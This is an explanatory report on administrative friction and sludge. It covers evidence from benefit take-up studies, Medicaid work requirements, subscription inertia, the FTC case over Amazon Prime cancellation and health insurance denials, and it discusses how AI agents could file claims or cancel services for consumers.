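# AI agents and administrative friction: how AI can add paperwork, delay and obstruction, and how it can remove them

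## What administrative friction is and when it stops people

Administrative friction is the time, effort, money and stress it takes to get an organisation to do something, such as pay a benefit, cancel a contract or reconsider a refusal. Enough of it can make people give up even though nobody has refused them. Apple's credit card customers could originally dispute a charge by sending a prefilled message from an Apple device. The dispute was then supposed to go to Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, which had agreed to investigate. In June 2020 Apple began also sending some customers a link to a second form asking for more information, and tens of thousands of them never completed it. According to a *Consent Order* (2024) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, Apple did not forward those disputes, and neither company investigated them or contacted the customers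 again. Some people waited a long time for their money, and Goldman reported some to credit agencies over the disputed sums. Apple accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB ended it in September 2025, after Apple had paid a $25 million penalty.

One extra form is very little friction. It did so much damage because nobody told customers that skipping it would end the dispute. The reporter Chris Colin faced far more friction, as he described on *Your Call Is Important to Us*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. His fairly new Ford lost power while he was driving, and several mechanics failed to find the cause. Ford told him it could not honour the warranty until someone replicated the fault. He spent months on the phone, explaining the problem again after each transfer and sometimes getting cut off. When he told other people about this, they described the point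 at which they stop disputing a parking ticket or a claim and just pay the $30 or $90.

### Burden, red tape, sludge and ordeals

Researchers study friction under several names, which come from different fields and imply different judgements about it. *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, by Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, compares four of these names.

Administrative burden is the friction people meet in dealing with government. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and periodic re-enrolment. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control from having to prove oneself to an official. They also argued that the level of burden is often a political choice, and an attractive one because few people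 notice it. They studied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in Wisconsin, where burdens changed under three governors in line with each one's politics.

People often call all of this red tape, but researchers use the term more narrowly. Studies of red tape have mostly looked at how rules affect an organisation's own employees, and they deal only with the work of compliance. The dominant definition also excludes any rule with a legitimate purpose, so red tape is always bad. By contrast, Moynihan and colleagues hold that an administrative burden may be justified, and that one has to examine it to find out.

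The word "sludge" has two meanings. The economist Richard Thaler coined it as the opposite of a nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented that helps people without removing any option. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), he applied it to "nudging for evil", and in an interview for Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he defined it by "friction and bad intentions". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Thaler's co-author on nudges, doesn't require bad intentions. His *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019) uses the word for friction of any size, good or bad, that people face when they want to go in some direction.

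Neither version is easy to use. One depends on intentions, which are hard to establish from outside and may not exist in any one person's head. A former call-centre manager told Colin that staff often hang up on purpose because managers penalise them for long calls, while executives may have asked only for a better number. Sunstein's version is so broad that it includes every security queue and every signature, so calling something sludge no longer means that anything is wrong with it. A definition between the two works better. Sludge is friction that works against the interests of the person who meets it and serves no purpose that would justify it. The CFPB reasoned similarly about Apple. It found a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably have avoided, with no countervailing benefit to consumers or competition, and it did not need to find that anyone at Apple wanted disputes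 to fail.

Dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to trick people or wear them down, overlap with sludge. The kind known as obstruction is sludge because it makes a task needlessly hard. Some dark patterns add no friction, such as a false countdown clock that hurries buyers along on a shopping site. An understaffed phone line can also be sludge, even though it involves no interface.

In theory, friction can help direct benefits to the people who need them most. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, asked how a government can do this when it cannot observe need directly. One of their answers was an ordeal, a burden that is of no use to anyone but that everyone must bear before qualifying. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10, and that applying takes 11 units from each. The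 first would still gain 89 and applies. The second would lose 1 and does not, so no official has to judge either person's need. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that "tedious administrative procedures" in welfare programmes may sort applicants in this way.

The example assumes that the procedure is equally burdensome for both people. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that the sorting improves if the burden is lighter for those who stand to gain more. It gets worse, and can reverse, if the burden is heavier for them. Suppose the person who would gain 100 is ill, has no car and is unsure of her English, so the same procedure is a burden of 110 for her but only 5 for the other applicant. Then she doesn't apply, and the other applicant, who would gain less, does. The ordeals that Eyal and Herlitz list from healthcare are long waits, travel and form-filling, all of which illness tends to make harder.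 Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, identifies the doubtful premise, which is that the people who drop out did not really need the service.

### The same step for different people

Sunstein says friction can serve legitimate purposes, such as preventing fraud, restraining impulse and protecting privacy, but concludes that in most cases these defences are more attractive in principle than in practice. Judging whether a particular step is justified is harder than the definitions suggest, because the same step can serve a good purpose for one person and none for another.

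An identity check on a benefit claim is a safeguard for someone whose name a thief is using to claim. For someone who sent the same documents to the same agency last month for another programme, it is sludge, since the agency learns nothing from seeing them again. For an honest claimant who is new to the agency and has lost her papers, the check has a real purpose but still shuts her out. How many people like her a programme should shut out to stop a given number of cheats is a question of value. Sunstein and Gosset's *Optimal Sludge?* (2020) reports a pilot survey on this trade-off. An overwhelming majority of respondents favoured letting some ineligible people receive benefits if that was necessary for eligible people to get theirs, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high.

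A cooling-off period before a loan pays out is a different sort of case, because it protects borrowers from themselves. A day's wait may save a gambler who applied at midnight, but it does nothing for a borrower who has compared lenders for a week and needs her car repaired by Monday to get to work, and she may miss a shift because of it. The lender cannot tell the two apart. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it helps people choose better by their own judgment, so the rule can be assessed by asking borrowers. If most are glad of the wait a month later, the rule is worthwhile, though it is still a nuisance to the second borrower.

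Interviews can also help some applicants and harm others. In a phone interview for food assistance, a caseworker may notice that an applicant forgot to list her rent, and so raise her award. Another applicant may miss the call because he is at work, and the agency closes his file. An agency could keep most of the benefit of the conversation and avoid much of the harm from a fixed appointment by letting people call when it suits them. When a step has both helpful and harmful parts, calling all of it a safeguard or all of it sludge hides the part that could change.

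### When trying is worth it

The ordeal example rests on a simple decision rule. Let *p* be the chance that a claim succeeds, *B* the benefit if it does, and *c* the cost of trying. A person acts when

*p* × *B* > *c*

Suppose a company owes a customer a $200 refund and she has an even chance of getting it if she pursues it. Her claim is worth $100 on average. If pursuing it takes three hours and she values her time at $40 an hour, she would spend $120 worth of her time, so it makes sense to give up. The company then keeps the $200 without ever having refused to pay. She would break even at two and a half hours, so adding half an hour to a process that takes two and a quarter hours would be enough to stop her. Smaller claims justify less time. At even odds, contesting a $30 parking ticket is worth about twenty-two minutes of her time.

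If an AI agent, software that can pursue the claim for her, needs only ten minutes of her time, that time costs her under $7 and she claims. The refund is then worth pursuing if the chance of success is better than one in thirty. This assumes that the agent argues as well as she would and is free to use. She would still claim if the agent cost $20 to use, but might not if it botched nearly every claim.

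The result depends on the value assigned to an hour. Sunstein used $20 for simplicity when he valued the 9.78 billion hours that Americans spent on federal paperwork in 2015 at $195.6 billion. At that rate the customer's three hours are worth $60, and she persists. Taken literally, the rule predicts that people on low pay will outlast people on high pay, which is also what ordeals are meant to achieve. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that burdens instead widen inequality. The most likely explanation is that a wage is a poor measure of how hard it is to spare an hour when someone cannot take a call during a shift or has to look after a child while on hold.

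The rule also counts only the time still to be spent. A customer who had already spent two hours, and knew that one remained, would weigh $100 against $40 and stay on the line. Colin's callers did not know how much time remained. Every dropped call sent them back to the beginning, and after a few of these a person has good reason to expect more.

Some of what stops people does not fit the formula well. Moynihan and colleagues warn that describing these obstacles as costs makes claimants sound as if they are doing a calculation, when what matters is how the process looks to them. In one survey they cite, 27% of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them said they would not apply. Many disliked depending on the government or did not want others to see them paying with food stamps. Feelings like shame could be given a value and included in *c*, but shorter forms would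 not reduce them.

Forgetting is different because the person never decides against acting. A rebate form in a drawer can pass the test every day until the deadline, while its owner keeps meaning to send it tomorrow. People who do not know about a benefit make no decision either. Moynihan and colleagues report a finding that 43% of those eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax refund for low-paid workers, had not heard of it. The Apple customers knew that they had a dispute, but not that it depended on a form.

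A rule applied to tasks one at a time also leaves out their combined burden. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) argue in *Micro-Costs* that modern life is full of tiny demands on attention, which add up to worse decisions and a general sense that things are badly run. Ten minutes is well worth spending to get a $200 refund, but forty such tasks take most of a working day.

### What an AI agent adds

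Here, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, filling in forms, emailing or phoning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed uses of the term in *Defining AI Agents* and found no settled definition, but the three that follow all describe software that acts. OpenAI emphasizes the result ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* counts as an agent any system that senses and changes its surroundings, partly on its own initiative and with tools when a goal requires them.

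This is how an agent differs from a chatbot that only advises. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority notes that chatbots and search engines have left decisions, coordination and follow-through to the user. In the refund example, a chatbot might find the right clause in the contract and draft the complaint, saving the customer half an hour. The remaining two and a half hours would still cost her $100, which is what the claim is worth, so she has no reason to pursue it. Advice mostly reduces learning costs. To reduce compliance costs, something has to fill in the form and wait on hold for her.

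How much friction an agent can remove depends partly on its tools, which determine what actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a person's Google Drive only if that person has enabled a suitable tool. Similarly, an agent with a browser but no phone line cannot cancel a contract that the company cancels only by phone. An agent's autonomy is separate from its tools and depends on how someone has configured the system. An agent that stops for approval at every step may need an hour of the customer's attention, worth $40, while a more autonomous one needs ten minutes but can also do more before she notices a mistake.

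It also matters who instructs an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. Here, a user's agent means more narrowly one that a consumer, patient or citizen directs. A company may run its own agent to handle refund requests, with the same kind of model and similar tools, but that agent takes its instructions from the company.

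## What paperwork does to benefit claimants

People who give up on a benefit claim are hard to count because they leave few records. The best evidence, most of it American, comes from places where an agency changed the paperwork for some people but not others and kept the benefit the same.

### What small changes do

Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, studied a case where claiming was already about as easy as it can be. Working with the US tax authority, they wrote to 35,050 Californians who had filed a 2009 tax return without claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and had not acted on an earlier reminder. Recipients only had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope. The typical recipient stood to gain over $500, on an income of about $14,000. If people claimed whenever the expected benefit outweighed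 the effort of trying, nearly all would have replied.

With the control letter, 14% claimed. A cleaner layout or a shorter worksheet raised this to 23%, and adding the possible credit amount to the headline of the simpler letter raised it to 31%. Text meant to ease stigma, or to point out how little time the form takes, made no difference. These people had already passed up the credit twice, so they were probably harder to persuade than most non-claimants, and the sums at stake were smaller than usual. Still, the share who claimed more than doubled, though the money was the same and the work hardly changed.

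Timing can matter as much as wording. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied San Francisco food stamp recipients who had to renew their benefits. Renewal requires an interview by the end of a given calendar month. Caseworkers spread the appointments over the month by going down a list of case numbers, so each person's date was effectively random. Anyone who missed an early appointment had weeks to reschedule, while someone who missed a late one might have only a few days.

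Across roughly 40,000 food stamp renewals, Homonoff and Somerville found that people with interviews at the end of the month were 11 percentage points less likely to renew than people with interviews at the start, a drop of 22%. The interview date does not affect a person's income, so eligibility cannot explain the gap. People with late dates were no less likely to complete the first interview they attempted, but they had less time to recover if something went wrong. Three quarters of those who lost food stamps this way came back fairly soon, and the other quarter stayed off for at least a year. The average loss was almost $600.

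Closing an office makes claiming harder for a whole neighbourhood. The US Social Security Administration has closed 118 field offices since 2000. Field office staff help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decision, so a closure adds friction without changing who qualifies. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. Neither number had recovered two years later.

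Awards fell by a larger percentage than applications, so the people who gave up generally had stronger cases than those who carried on. The average affected postcode had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter. So roughly four in five of the people who gave up would have got benefits, compared with a little over half of applicants in the comparison areas.

Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices that stayed open, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. The average wait for a walk-in visitor rose by less than five minutes, but the number of applications that took over 40 days to process rose by 70%. Awards also fell by about 9% in the areas those neighbouring offices had always served.

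### Two large removals from Medicaid

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to work 80 hours a month, do an equivalent activity such as job training, or qualify for an exemption. They also had to report this online every month. Recipients lost coverage if they missed the hours or the reports for three months within a year (Folse, Bridges and DiGiorgio, 2024, *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?*). The state had removed 18,000 adults by early 2019, and a federal judge halted the rule that April.

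Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults by phone before, during and after Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement. They compared the affected age group with younger and older Arkansans and with people in three other states. While the rule was in force, coverage through Medicaid or the state's subsidised insurance plans fell by 13.2 percentage points. The share with no insurance rose by only 7.1 points, so some people may have found other insurance. Employment did not rise. More than 95% of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt, so the rule could have changed few people's behaviour. Most of the people the state removed had never submitted a report.

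State and federal officials had argued that the rule needed more time to affect employment. The survey's last round, 18 months after the rule began, still showed no gain in employment, although by then the rule had been on hold for nine months and coverage had mostly recovered. Only 15% of those contacted answered the survey. The researchers also could not link answers to state records, so they could not tell exactly who had lost coverage because of the rule.

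The effect on health is less clear. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who had lost coverage in the previous year, for whatever reason, 56% had put off care because of the cost and 64% had put off taking medicines. Both rates were significantly higher than among people who had kept their coverage. Yet researchers writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative US think tank, found no detectable change in preventable hospital stays or emergency visits when they compared adults subject to the rule with those whose age exempted them. Both findings can be true, because hospital records over a short period would miss most of the harm from skipped prescriptions and unpaid bills. But the lack of change in hospital use counts against the claim that the rule quickly made many people seriously ill.

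A far larger round of removals began in April 2023. During the pandemic, states had largely stopped removing people from Medicaid, and enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme grew from 71 million to 94 million (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024, *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes*). States then rechecked everyone's eligibility. A removal is "procedural" when the state could not establish whether a person was eligible, usually because the renewal was incomplete. Data from KFF, a health policy research organisation, show that 74% of removals were procedural in the first month and 66% in the twelfth, after states had tried to reduce them.

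Hong and Hopkins (2026), in *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections*, point out that the two thirds removed for procedural reasons include people who knew they no longer qualified and ignored the form. Whether people re-enroll is a rough indication of whether they were still eligible. In a pre-pandemic Wisconsin study that they cite, 20% of new enrollees lost coverage at the renewal deadline, and nearly half of those were enrolled again within a year. Among people who failed to renew food stamps in San Francisco, about half returned within months. Some of those who returned may have become eligible again in the meantime, and some who never returned were eligible all along, as the effect of the interview dates shows.

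### Do hurdles select the needy?

In their ordeal argument, Nichols and Zeckhauser defend hurdles such as paperwork by assuming that a hurdle is about equally burdensome for everyone, and that people in greater need value the benefit more and so will put up with more to get it.

Hurdles burden claimants more than the time they take would suggest. Deshpande and Li calculated that people who gave up after an office closure were behaving as if an hour of their time were worth $100, five times the value that Sunstein used. Many had earned under $5,000 a year before applying, so they probably weren't protecting valuable working hours. More likely, the process was difficult for them in ways other than the time it took. After the closures, applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Similarly, Bhargava and Manoli found that complicated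 letters did the most harm to the poorest people in their sample, although the form took everyone only a few minutes.

Food stamps pay more to people with lower incomes, but a larger benefit can only motivate people who know about it. The best test of this is a randomised trial in Pennsylvania, reported in *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019). It covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid but not food stamps, and who therefore probably qualified for food stamps too. One group got a letter and a reminder postcard with the state office's phone number. Another got nearly identical mail with the number of a charity whose staff would help them apply. The rest got nothing. After nine months, 6% of those who got no mail had enrolled in food stamps, compared with 11% of those given the state office's number and 18% of those offered the charity's help.

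The letters and the help brought in people who were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. The average monthly benefit was $146 among enrollees who got no mail and $101 among those in the group offered help. If the people who would have enrolled anyway received $146 in both groups, those who enrolled only because of the help received about $80. They had also been less ill, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. So in this case the hurdles had been keeping out people with less need, as the ordeal argument predicts.

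Those people may still have been wrong to think that applying wasn't worthwhile. Older households in Pennsylvania usually keep food stamps for 36 months before they must renew, so someone entitled to just $16 a month would receive $576. About three quarters of applications succeed, which makes the expected benefit $432. That is far more than the cost of applying, which is about $110, based on an old survey that found it took about five hours ($100 at Sunstein's rate) and about $10 in expenses. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's own model likewise suggests that people underestimate what they would get, and that needier people underestimate it more. Help with applying may therefore do a lot for someone who wrongly thinks the benefit is tiny, even if she is not among the poorest, but it will do little for someone who has correctly worked out that she would barely gain.

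About 70% of the people who received the letters never phoned, and on average they were needier than those who did. So the letters and phone line removed hurdles for the better-off members of a poor population. The trial does not show who would enrol if another approach reached the rest.

Clearer evidence in favour of hurdles comes from an Indonesian study by Alatas and colleagues (2016), summarised by Deshpande and Li. A welfare programme there had been enrolling households automatically. When the researchers required some households to apply in person instead, better-off households disproportionately stayed away, and a larger share of the money went to the poor.

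The office closures sorted people differently. Applications fell by only 3% among people with the most severe conditions, who perhaps had both the clearest need and the most help from others. They fell by 5% among people whom the agency would never have approved, the group an ordeal is supposed to deter. The largest drops were among people in between, whose outcomes depend most on documents and persistence. Applications fell by 17% among people with serious conditions that might improve, and by 34% among people whom the agency would have refused at first and approved on appeal.

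Homonoff and Somerville found that people in San Francisco who lost food stamps because of a late interview appointment were as needy as the average recipient, so the interview date was not a useful way to decide who kept benefits. In Arkansas, keeping benefits depended on filing monthly reports online, which is a different test from whether someone worked or needed help.

The type of hurdle alone does not determine how well it screens out people who need the benefit less. The Indonesian and disability results fit the idea that hurdles made of time and travel screen better than those made of forms and memory. But the food stamp application in Pennsylvania consists largely of forms and documents, and it kept out the less needy. Who drops out also depends on who was already close to giving up, and that differs between programmes. An agency that defends a hurdle as a screen would have to check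 who gave up or never applied, and the usual statistics on approvals and refusals do not include these people.

### What hurdles save

Besides sorting people by need, governments use paperwork to check who qualifies and to prevent fraud. Some claimants aren't entitled to benefits, and incomes change, so a programme that never rechecked anyone would pay a growing number of people who are no longer eligible. Easier enrolment can also attract fraud by intermediaries. Hong and Hopkins note that some agents and brokers who earn commission for signing people up to subsidised US health insurance have enrolled people fraudulently or switched them to plans they did not want.

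Totals for "improper payments" are a poor measure of fraud. US agencies count a payment as improper if it went to the wrong person or in the wrong amount, or if the file lacks the documents to show that it was correct. An agency can therefore lower its total by demanding more documents, even if it still pays out just as much money in error.

Processing claims also costs money. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite an estimate of $178 a year for each food stamp recipient, almost as much as the $192 a year that a person on $16 a month receives. For claims that small, making it easier to apply costs the public nearly two dollars for each dollar that reaches the claimant. The case for helping is much stronger for the average new enrollee in Pennsylvania, who received about $1,300 a year. Deshpande and Li estimate that the office closures' costs to society were 5.4 times their benefits, or $1.2 billion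 in total for all 118. This assumes that the government's standard of who is disabled enough is right. If only the most severely disabled people deserve disability benefits, the closures' benefits to society exceed their costs.

The savings also depend on whether people reapply after they lose a benefit. Those who do must start from scratch, and such cases can cost up to twice as much to administer as a successful renewal. People who don't reapply cost the agency nothing but may each lose $2,000 in a year. An agency that looks only at its own budget would see the people who reapply as the problem, although people who stay away lose far more.

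Budget forecasts include the coverage that eligible people lose because of paperwork. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what bills will cost, expects 2.9 million people to lose coverage in 2034 because they fail to meet the new federal work rules for Medicaid, and another 2.8 million to lose it because of the extra steps, even though they meet the rules or are exempt. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone intends those losses, since a forecast that assumed everyone would complete the forms would be wrong. But part of the projected saving comes from people who are still entitled to coverage, so anything that got them through the paperwork would cost the government money.

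### How much a helper adds

In the Pennsylvania trial, the charity's staff asked callers questions, filled in and submitted the application, explained which documents to send and dealt with follow-up questions from the state. About 30% of people phoned in both groups that got mail, so the difference between the groups comes from what happened during and after the call. Of those who phoned the charity, 60% applied and 45% enrolled, compared with 31% and 23% of those who phoned the state office. Applications succeeded at about the same rate in both groups, which suggests that the staff mainly got people to apply who would otherwise have stopped.

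Help of this kind has worked elsewhere. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite an experiment in which telling low-income students about financial aid had no detectable effect on college enrolment, but also helping them complete a streamlined application raised it by 8 percentage points. Agencies can get part of the effect by changing their own process. In *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues let some of 65,000 food stamp applicants in Los Angeles phone for their interview when it suited them instead of waiting for an appointment, and approvals rose by 6 percentage points.

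Offering help is much less effective if few people accept it. In *Navigating Medicaid*, Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025) sent written reminders to people whose Medicaid was about to expire, then phoned some of them with a recorded offer of help. The call raised renewals by 1 percentage point. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 21 points among people who sought help, which implies that the call prompted only about one person in twenty to seek it. More than a fifth of the addresses or phone numbers may have been wrong. Hong and Hopkins likewise judge that publicly funded enrolment helpers have had a very small effect on health insurance take-up and automatic enrolment a large one.

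An AI agent that files benefit claims should be compared with the phone staff in Pennsylvania rather than with a claimant who has no help. The staff roughly doubled enrolment among people who made contact. They spent an average of 47 minutes with each caller who applied and 30 minutes with each who did not, or about three hours for each enrolment beyond what the state's own line achieved. The programme cost about $60 per additional enrollee, against $20 for letters alone. An agent could plausibly bring the $60 down, but to enrol more people overall it would also have to reach some of the 70% who never called.

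## What firms earn when cancelling and claiming are hard

A company can profit from friction by charging customers who would otherwise have cancelled and by keeping money that people would otherwise have claimed. Economists have estimated the first gain by looking at what customers do when a subscription stops renewing automatically. The second is harder to measure, because a company may have had good reason to refuse a claim that the customer then dropped.

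### What inertia adds to subscription revenue

While a subscription renews automatically, a customer who likes the service and one who has forgotten about it look the same in the company's records. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happens when a bank replaces an expired or missing payment card. The two customers then behave differently, because the subscription usually ends unless the customer gives the company the new card details.

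They used records from a large US card network for 2017 to 2021 and studied ten large services, which their data agreement did not let them name. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, choosing accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level on the new cards, so people had not generally stopped using those accounts. This makes it less likely that they had simply moved their subscriptions to another card.

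To turn these drops into money, Einav and colleagues had to assume a reason for the inertia. In their first model, a subscriber has some chance *λ* of paying attention to the subscription in any given month, and when she does, she cancels if it is worth less to her than its price. Someone who permanently stops wanting the service therefore pays, on average, for a further

1/*λ* − 1

months. The average *λ* across the ten services was 0.18, which works out at about four and a half unwanted months, or $68 for a service that costs $15 a month. For the service with the least attentive customers, *λ* was 0.045, which means 21 unwanted months and about $318. In the second model, customers always pay attention but cancelling takes effort, so they put up with a service they no longer want until it is bad enough to be worth the trouble.

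Under the first model, inertia raised revenue by an average of 87% compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid. Under the second, it raised revenue by 120% compared with subscriptions that end each month unless the customer renews. The effect varied widely between services. At one, inattention lengthened the average subscription from 20.4 months to 23.8 and added 14% to revenue. At another, it lengthened the average subscription from 3.9 months to 14.2 and added 230%, so about 70% of that company's subscription revenue came from months that attentive customers would not have paid for. With only ten services, Einav and colleagues could not say why the effect varied.

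These estimates are rough. They assume that people who leave never come back, which makes inertia look more profitable than it is, because about a fifth of those who stopped paying for at least two months returned within the study period. Some companies can also obtain new card details automatically, so some of their forgetful customers never had to choose whether to stay, which biases the estimates the other way. The study also treats who signs up, and at what price, as fixed. In *Discussion*, a set of slides responding to the paper, Strulov-Shlain accepted that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but thought it unclear how bad this is. A person who doesn't bother to enter a new card number may have been mildly glad of the service while it renewed automatically.

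The study measures what companies earn from inertia, whatever its cause. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more than the effort of cancelling, and a service with a simple cancel button could still earn a lot from people who forget to cancel. They estimate that making customers actively choose every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

### Leaving Amazon Prime

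Some companies also make cancelling harder for people who have remembered. Amazon Prime, a membership that includes fast delivery and video, costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the US and brings in $25 billion a year in fees. Inside the company, the online process for cancelling was called "Iliad". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023. Its *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes how the process worked on a computer:

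1. The customer opened the Prime page from a menu on Amazon's home page, where the link was the eleventh item in the third column.
2. She clicked "Manage Membership", which revealed three options.
3. She chose the last one, "End Membership". This did not end her membership but took her to the first Iliad page.
4. That page summarised her use of Prime and linked to deals, films and music. Following any of those links took her out of the process. To go on, she had to pick "Continue to Cancel" over "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits".
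5. The second page offered a switch to annual payment, and cheaper membership for students and people on government assistance. She had to click "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. The third page had five buttons. Three of them reminded her later, kept the membership or paused it. The fourth ended it when the current billing period ran out, and the fifth ended it at once with a partial refund.

Cancelling Amazon Prime on a phone took at least eight clicks across eight pages, while joining took one or two clicks. Amazon introduced this cancellation process, which it called Iliad, in 2016 and simplified it only in spring 2023, shortly before the FTC sued. Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reported that Amazon pointed out customers could also cancel through customer service or online chat. But according to the FTC, Amazon required its customer service staff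 to steer people towards Iliad.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites a report by Insider, drawn from internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, its six-click cancellation process. If six clicks take three minutes, that time is worth $2 to someone who values an hour at $40, and cancelling saves her $14.99 a month. If people simply weighed the effort against the saving, hardly anyone would give up, and cancellations would barely have fallen.

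Confusing labels may explain part of this. An *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington records that the button on the first Iliad page used to read "Cancel My Benefits" or something similar, though it only led to the next page. A customer who clicked it and closed the window could easily have believed she had cancelled, much as Apple's card customers did not know that their dispute depended on a second form. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but not in the US until October 2022.

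The FTC had evidence that many people who started cancelling but did not finish had not clicked a button to keep their membership, and used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Amazon had evidence that consumers could readily find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and that other digital subscriptions had similar ones. The judge decided that a reasonable jury could agree with either side about whether cancelling was "simple", as the law requires. He ruled against Amazon on a separate point, finding that it had collected customers' payment details before telling them Prime's terms.

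Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial began and before the jury reached a verdict. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would cover an estimated 35 million people who had joined unwittingly or had trouble cancelling. Amazon must now let people cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process cannot be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The $2.5 billion equals about a tenth of one year's Prime fees, though the practices lasted several years. Refunds were capped at $51 each, and Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement* (2026) reported that people who had not received one automatically had to submit a claim form by 27 July 2026.

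### Refusals that few people contest

Health insurers refuse payment openly, and patients can appeal, but few do. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance, denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of these denials to their insurers, or about 0.3%. Insurers reversed 34% of the denials appealed, which is roughly one in 950 of all denials.

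A survey that the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, published in June 2026 seems to contradict this. In *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, 21% of privately insured working-age adults reported that, in the past year, an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of them had appealed.

Much of the gap arises because KFF's data count claims and the survey counts people. Suppose a patient has 30 claims in a year, her insurer denies six, and she appeals one. In KFF's data, her insurer denied 20% of her claims and she appealed 17% of the denials. The survey would count her as one person who had a denial and appealed. The survey also relies on memory, so it probably misses denials that never troubled the patient, such as one that a clinic fixed by correcting a billing code and resubmitting the claim. Some respondents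 may have counted an angry phone call as an appeal.

The two sources also cover different insurance. KFF's figures leave out employers' plans and the 20 states, plus the District of Columbia, that do not use HealthCare.gov. The survey firm SSRS interviewed 4,589 people with insurance from an employer or the individual market. Its survey also includes refusals of prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for treatment, and 13% of respondents reported such a refusal. KFF's 19% refers to claims for care patients had already received.

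KFF's data are therefore better for judging how many refusals go unchallenged, while the survey is more useful on how refusals affect people. Of those who had a prior authorization denial, 41% said it delayed care and 28% said it made a health problem worse, according to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026). Of those who had a claim denied after treatment, 43% were still paying off the resulting debt.

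People who had not appealed often doubted that they had the right to or that it would help, or did not know whom to contact. Yet at a 34% chance of success, contesting a $200 denial is worth $68 on average, which would justify over three hours' work at $20 an hour. KFF also found that marketplace insurers denied an average of 18% of standard prior authorization requests in 2025 and overturned an average of 43% of the denials that were appealed. People presumably appeal the cases they have most reason to think they will win, so these success rates don't show that a third or more of all denials are mistaken.

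If appealed claims are of average size, internal appeals lead an insurer to pay about 21 cents of every $200 it denies. It pays more when doctors correct and resubmit claims. But even before AI made denials cheaper to issue, an insurer that denied too much would have lost little money to appeals and learned little from them about the problem.

### What prior authorization saves

Insurers defend these checks by arguing that doctors sometimes order care that is not worth its price. The best evidence for this comes from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that Medicare randomly assigns some low-income members to a default drug plan. Plans differ in which drugs need prior authorization, so chance determined whether similar people needed it for a given drug.

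The requirement cut use of the drug by about 27%. Around half of the patients it deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. Drug spending fell by $96 per member per year, while the paperwork cost about $10. Much of this saving may come without any denial, because a doctor who expects a form may prescribe something else. The 18% denial rate for marketplace plans does not count requests that were never made.

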